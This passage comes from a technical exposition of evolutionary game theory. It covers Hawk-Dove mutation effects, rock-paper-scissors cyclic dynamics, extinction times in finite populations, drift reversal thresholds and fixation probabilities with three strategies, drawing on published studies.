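or is the nearest pure strategy if this falls outside the range from 0 to 1. Tarnita and colleagues simulated a game with a prize of 2 and an injury cost of 5, so that p* is 0.4. In a population of ten with one mutation per generation, the formula gives 0.35, and the simulated abundances agreed well with the theory. At eight or more mutations per generation, the formula makes pure Dove the most common strategy. Constant mutation then keeps overall Hawk play near 0.5, which is above the equilibrium of 0.4, so an individual does best by never playing Hawk. Selection still favours the ESS, but the ESS is no longer the most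 common strategy.

With Nδ = 0.1 and rare mutation in the running example, the half-and-half strategy is only 0.8% more common than average, and pure Hawk and pure Dove are 1.7% less common. Selection this weak can't hold a mixture of Hawks and Doves near its equilibrium, so the result doesn't apply to the long-lived mixtures that compete with mixers under stronger selection. Abundances averaged over time also don't show which strategies are present together, because a population that is usually uniform but occasionally changes its strategy can have the same averages as one that always contains many types.

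## Three strategies in a cycle

With three strategies, a population that leaves the mixed equilibrium can circle it, whereas with two it can only move back towards it or further away. Rock–paper–scissors is the simplest game in which circling occurs, because each strategy beats one of the others and loses to the third.

*Cyclic dominance and biodiversity in well-mixed populations* (Claussen and Traulsen, 2008) describes a lizard whose males play such a game. Orange-throated males hold large territories with several females. Yellow-striped males hold no territory and sneak matings with females in the orange males' territories. Blue-throated males keep a territory small enough to guard one female against sneakers, but once sneakers are rare, males with large territories do better again. Three strains of the bacterium *E. coli* form a similar cycle. One makes a poison that kills the second.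 The third resists the poison and outgrows the strain that makes it, but the vulnerable strain outgrows the resistant one because resistance slows growth.

### Which way the population spirals

Let a win earn 1, a tie 0 and a loss −s, where s is positive:

| | against Rock | against Paper | against Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock earns | 0 | −s | 1 |
| Paper earns | 1 | 0 | −s |
| Scissors earns | −s | 1 | 0 |

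Let the shares of Rock, Paper and Scissors be x, y and z. For every value of s, the replicator equation has a mixed equilibrium where each share is one third. The product xyz indicates how far the population is from this equilibrium, since it is 1/27 there and falls to zero when a strategy is missing.

The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its factors. Here that is the sum of the three payoffs, 1 − s, minus three times the average payoff, which is (1 − s)(xy + yz + zx). So

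d(xyz)/dt = (1 − s)·q·xyz, where q = 1 − 3(xy + yz + zx).

The quantity q is zero at the equilibrium and positive everywhere else, so s alone determines the direction:

| Loss | Path under the replicator equation |
|---|---|
| s < 1 | Spirals in to the equilibrium |
| s = 1 | Repeats the same closed orbit forever |
| s > 1 | Spirals out towards the edge, where a strategy is missing |

Claussen and Traulsen explain this by the size of the penalty for losing. When it is large, players do best to avoid losing by playing what the majority plays, which makes the majority larger, but when it is small, winning occasionally matters more. The value of s does not change which strategy beats which, so the pairwise invasion tests give the same results in all three cases.

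When s is above 1, the population approaches a *heteroclinic cycle*, a path along the edge that passes close to all-Rock, all-Paper and all-Scissors in turn. Each time around, the population comes closer to the pure states and stays near them longer. In an infinite population, a strategy can become arbitrarily rare and still recover. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (Topaz, 2025) studies a political model with a heteroclinic cycle. In its finite-population simulations, the cycle continues only if something reintroduces the strategies that die out.

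### Why neutral orbits give no protection

At s = 1, selection keeps xyz constant but does not restore it after a disturbance. Chance changes xyz at every birth and lowers it on average. If a Rock player replaces a Paper player, xyz changes by z[(y − x)/N − 1/N²]. The opposite replacement changes it by z[(x − y)/N − 1/N²]. Over all three pairs of strategies, the terms in 1/N cancel on average, while the terms in 1/N² are always negative. Under the local comparison rule, xyz therefore shrinks by an expected fraction of 3/N² per step, whatever the frequencies of the three strategies.

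In *Coexistence versus extinction in the stochastic cyclic Lotka-Volterra model*, Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2006) describe the result as a random walk from orbit to orbit that ends when the population reaches the edge. They measure time so that each individual takes part in one interaction per unit on average. The chance that a strategy has died out by time t then depends only on t/N, and their simulations with 100, 200 and 500 individuals fall on a single curve. They estimate the mean time to the first extinction at about 0.62N. According to their formula, about five in six populations have lost a strategy by time N. Doubling the population only doubles the mean time to the first extinction, whereas the lifetime of an attracting mixture of two strategies grows exponentially with N.

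Once one strategy dies out, a second soon does too. If Rock dies out first, nothing is left to beat Scissors, so Scissors usually eliminates Paper within a number of generations proportional to ln N. The survivor is therefore usually the strategy that the first extinct strategy used to beat.

Reichenbach and colleagues report that their model agrees qualitatively with a flask experiment in which the three *E. coli* strains never coexisted. But in a neutral cycle with a million cells, the first extinction would take more than half a million generations on average, which is too slow to explain a rapid loss in a large culture. Claussen and Traulsen report that the experiments point to s below 1 for the lizards and above 1 for these bacteria. A value above 1 fits the rapid loss better.

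Selection neither restores nor destroys a neutral orbit, so the outcome can depend on other features of the population. Chacón, González-Casanova and colleagues (2026), in *Dormancy stabilizes non-transitive competitive dynamics*, add a seed bank to the game, so that some individuals inherit their type from earlier generations. The seed bank holds an average of past populations, which lies nearer the centre of the cycle than the current population, so inheriting from it makes the neutral equilibrium attracting. In their simulations without a seed bank, one type took over a medium-sized population after about 150 generations and a small one in under 50. With a seed bank, no type took over in the first 250 generations.

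Networks can have a similar effect. In *Stabilization of biodiversity in the coevolutionary rock-paper-scissors game on complex networks* (2010), Schütt and Claussen find that under strong selection, the time to the first extinction grows exponentially with N on networks with a few large hubs, even at s = 1. Under one of the three updating rules they tested, however, these networks shortened that time. Hubs also made the mixture disappear sooner in Assaf and Mobilia's two-strategy coexistence game.

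### The time to the first extinction

In *Mean extinction times in cyclic coevolutionary rock-paper-scissors dynamics*, Schütt and Claussen (2010) measured this extinction time in well-mixed populations of varying size. They used three updating rules: the Moran process, the local comparison rule and the Fermi rule, the copying rule from Wu and colleagues' main analysis. They ran each rule with s at 0.8, 1 and 1.2, under weak and strong selection, and averaged 1,000 runs for each data point.

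At s = 1, the mean time to the first loss was about 0.54N² steps under all three rules, whatever the strength of selection. This is close to the 0.575N² steps that the diffusion approximation gives for three equally common neutral types, so a cycle with s = 1 does little to change how long all three strategies survive. The study's version of the Moran process carries out only about half of the replacements it proposes, so the version used in earlier sections would take about half as many steps.

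At s = 0.8, the mean time grew as N² multiplied by an exponential in N, and at s = 1.2 it was shorter than at s = 1. Schütt and Claussen also derived an approximate formula for the local comparison rule, which agrees well with their simulations. With w = 0.5, it gives these mean times in generations of N steps:

| N | s = 0.8 | s = 1 | s = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69 | 59 | 53 |
| 1,000 | 3,800 | 590 | 240 |
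| 3,000 | 3.6 million | 1,800 | 300 |

Whether the equilibrium attracts or repels hardly affects the times in the population of 100, but it changes them by a factor of about 12,000 in the population of 3,000.

For s above 1, once chance has moved the population a noticeable distance from the equilibrium, selection carries it to the edge in a number of generations that grows only as ln N. The extinction time therefore can't keep a term proportional to N² in very large populations, although Schütt and Claussen suggest it does. The term also disappears from their own formula in the limit, but the formula misses the logarithm. *The edge of neutral evolution in social dilemmas* (2009) classifies games by their extinction times, which grow logarithmically with N if coexistence is unstable, as a power of N if it is neutral and exponentially if it is stable.

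### Drift reversal

The small difference between 69 and 59 generations at N = 100 suggests that noise can overwhelm an attracting equilibrium. Claussen and Traulsen calculated the population size at which this happens. They call the effect drift reversal, where "drift" means average movement, as it does in physics.

Let k be the strength of selection per unit of payoff, which is w/Δ in the local comparison rule. The calculation has four steps:

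1. Selection changes xyz by k(1 − s)·q·xyz/N per step on average. For s below 1 this is an increase, so it moves the population inward.
2. Noise lowers xyz by 3xyz/N² per step on average, which moves the population outward.
3. Averaged over all possible mixtures with equal weight, xyz is 1/60 and q·xyz is 1/420. The average change in xyz is therefore k(1 − s)/(420N) − 1/(20N²).
4. This is zero at the critical population size N_c = 21/(k(1 − s)).

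For the s = 0.8 column of the table, the largest payoff difference Δ is 1.8, so k = 0.5/1.8 ≈ 0.278 and the threshold N_c is 378. A population of 100 moves outward on average, even though the replicator equation spirals inward, and a population of 1,000 moves inward. The threshold depends on the updating rule. In Claussen and Traulsen's example, with k = 0.45 and s = 0.8, it is 233 under local comparison. A weak-selection approximation to the Moran process with w = 0.45 gives 2 + 42/(w(1 − s)) ≈ 469. With payoffs measured in the lizards, the threshold can be as low as 20 under strong selection.

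At s = 1 there is no threshold, because the inward term is zero and every finite population moves outward. As s approaches 1 from below, N_c grows without limit.

The threshold is not perfectly sharp, because the direction of movement also depends on the current mixture. Comparing the first two steps shows that xyz is expected to increase only where q is greater than 3/(k(1 − s)N). At N_c this cut-off is 1/7. At this size, a population split 60%, 20% and 20% moves inward on average, while one split 50%, 30% and 20% moves outward. Very close to the equilibrium, noise pushes finite populations of any size outward. Above N_c, the population still fluctuates around the equilibrium but tends to turn back before reaching the edge.

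N_c gives equal weight to all mixtures, including many that a population rarely visits, so it doesn't measure how long the three strategies last. In a population of size N_c with any s below 1, the first extinction takes only about 1.8 times as long as it would at s = 1, according to Schütt and Claussen's formula. The exponential factor in the extinction time is about 4 at N_c, so N_c roughly marks where exponential growth begins to matter. Long coexistence requires a population several times N_c.

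### Which two-strategy tools still work

The same proof shows that absorption is certain with three strategies, and the deterministic approximation theorem still holds over any fixed length of time. But when the orbits are neutral, the replicator equation remains a good approximation only for a time proportional to N.

The exact fixation formula for two strategies does not extend to three. It applies only when the state is a single count that changes by at most one at each step, so that each increase in the fixation probability is a known multiple of the one before. With three strategies, the state is a point on a triangular grid with up to six neighbours, and the population can go around any given point. The fixation probability at each point is still a weighted average of those at its neighbours, but this relation no longer determines the increases one after another.

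Ferreira and Neves (2018), in *Fixation probabilities for the Moran process with three or more strategies*, show that these averages form a system of (N − 1)(N − 2)/2 linear equations with exactly one solution. A population of 100 gives 4,851 equations, and a population of 1,000 gives 498,501. The old formula still applies along the sides of the triangle, where only two strategies remain, and supplies the known values the system needs.

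Ferreira and Neves also bound a type's chance of taking over by comparing the three-strategy process with simpler one-dimensional ones. If the three types have constant fitnesses, the best type's chance lies between what it would be if all its opponents were the second-best type and what it would be if they were all the worst type. In rock–paper–scissors, such bounds rule out little, because Rock almost always wins against a large population of Scissors and almost always loses against a large population of Paper.

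If a population starts with equal numbers of all three strategies, then by symmetry each has a one in three chance of taking over, for every s and every N. This result is exact, but it leaves out how long the strategies coexist, which is important because the same probability applies whether the mixture lasts 300 generations or millions.

With mutation, the process still has a unique stationary distribution, but the product formula no longer gives it, because a population with three strategies can go round the cycle and return to its starting point without retracing its steps.

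The rare-mutation method still works with three strategies, because one mutant type at a time meets one resident type. Traulsen and Hauert apply it to a game in which people can contribute to a shared project, free-ride on it or stay out for a small fixed income. Free-riders beat contributors, those who stay out beat free-riders, and contributors beat those who stay out. Under strong selection, a single mutant of the winning type is certain to take over in the first two cases. A lone contributor takes over a population of people who stay out only half the time, because it has nobody to work with and does no better than the residents. The population therefore spends half its time with everyone staying out, a quarter with everyone contributing and a quarter with everyone free-riding.

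For rock–paper–scissors, the same method predicts that the population spends one third of its time in each pure state, whatever the value of s. But if s is below 1, the third strategy may appear while the second is still replacing the first. The three can then settle into a mixture that lasts exponentially long, so the method is accurate for a large population only if mutation is extremely rare.
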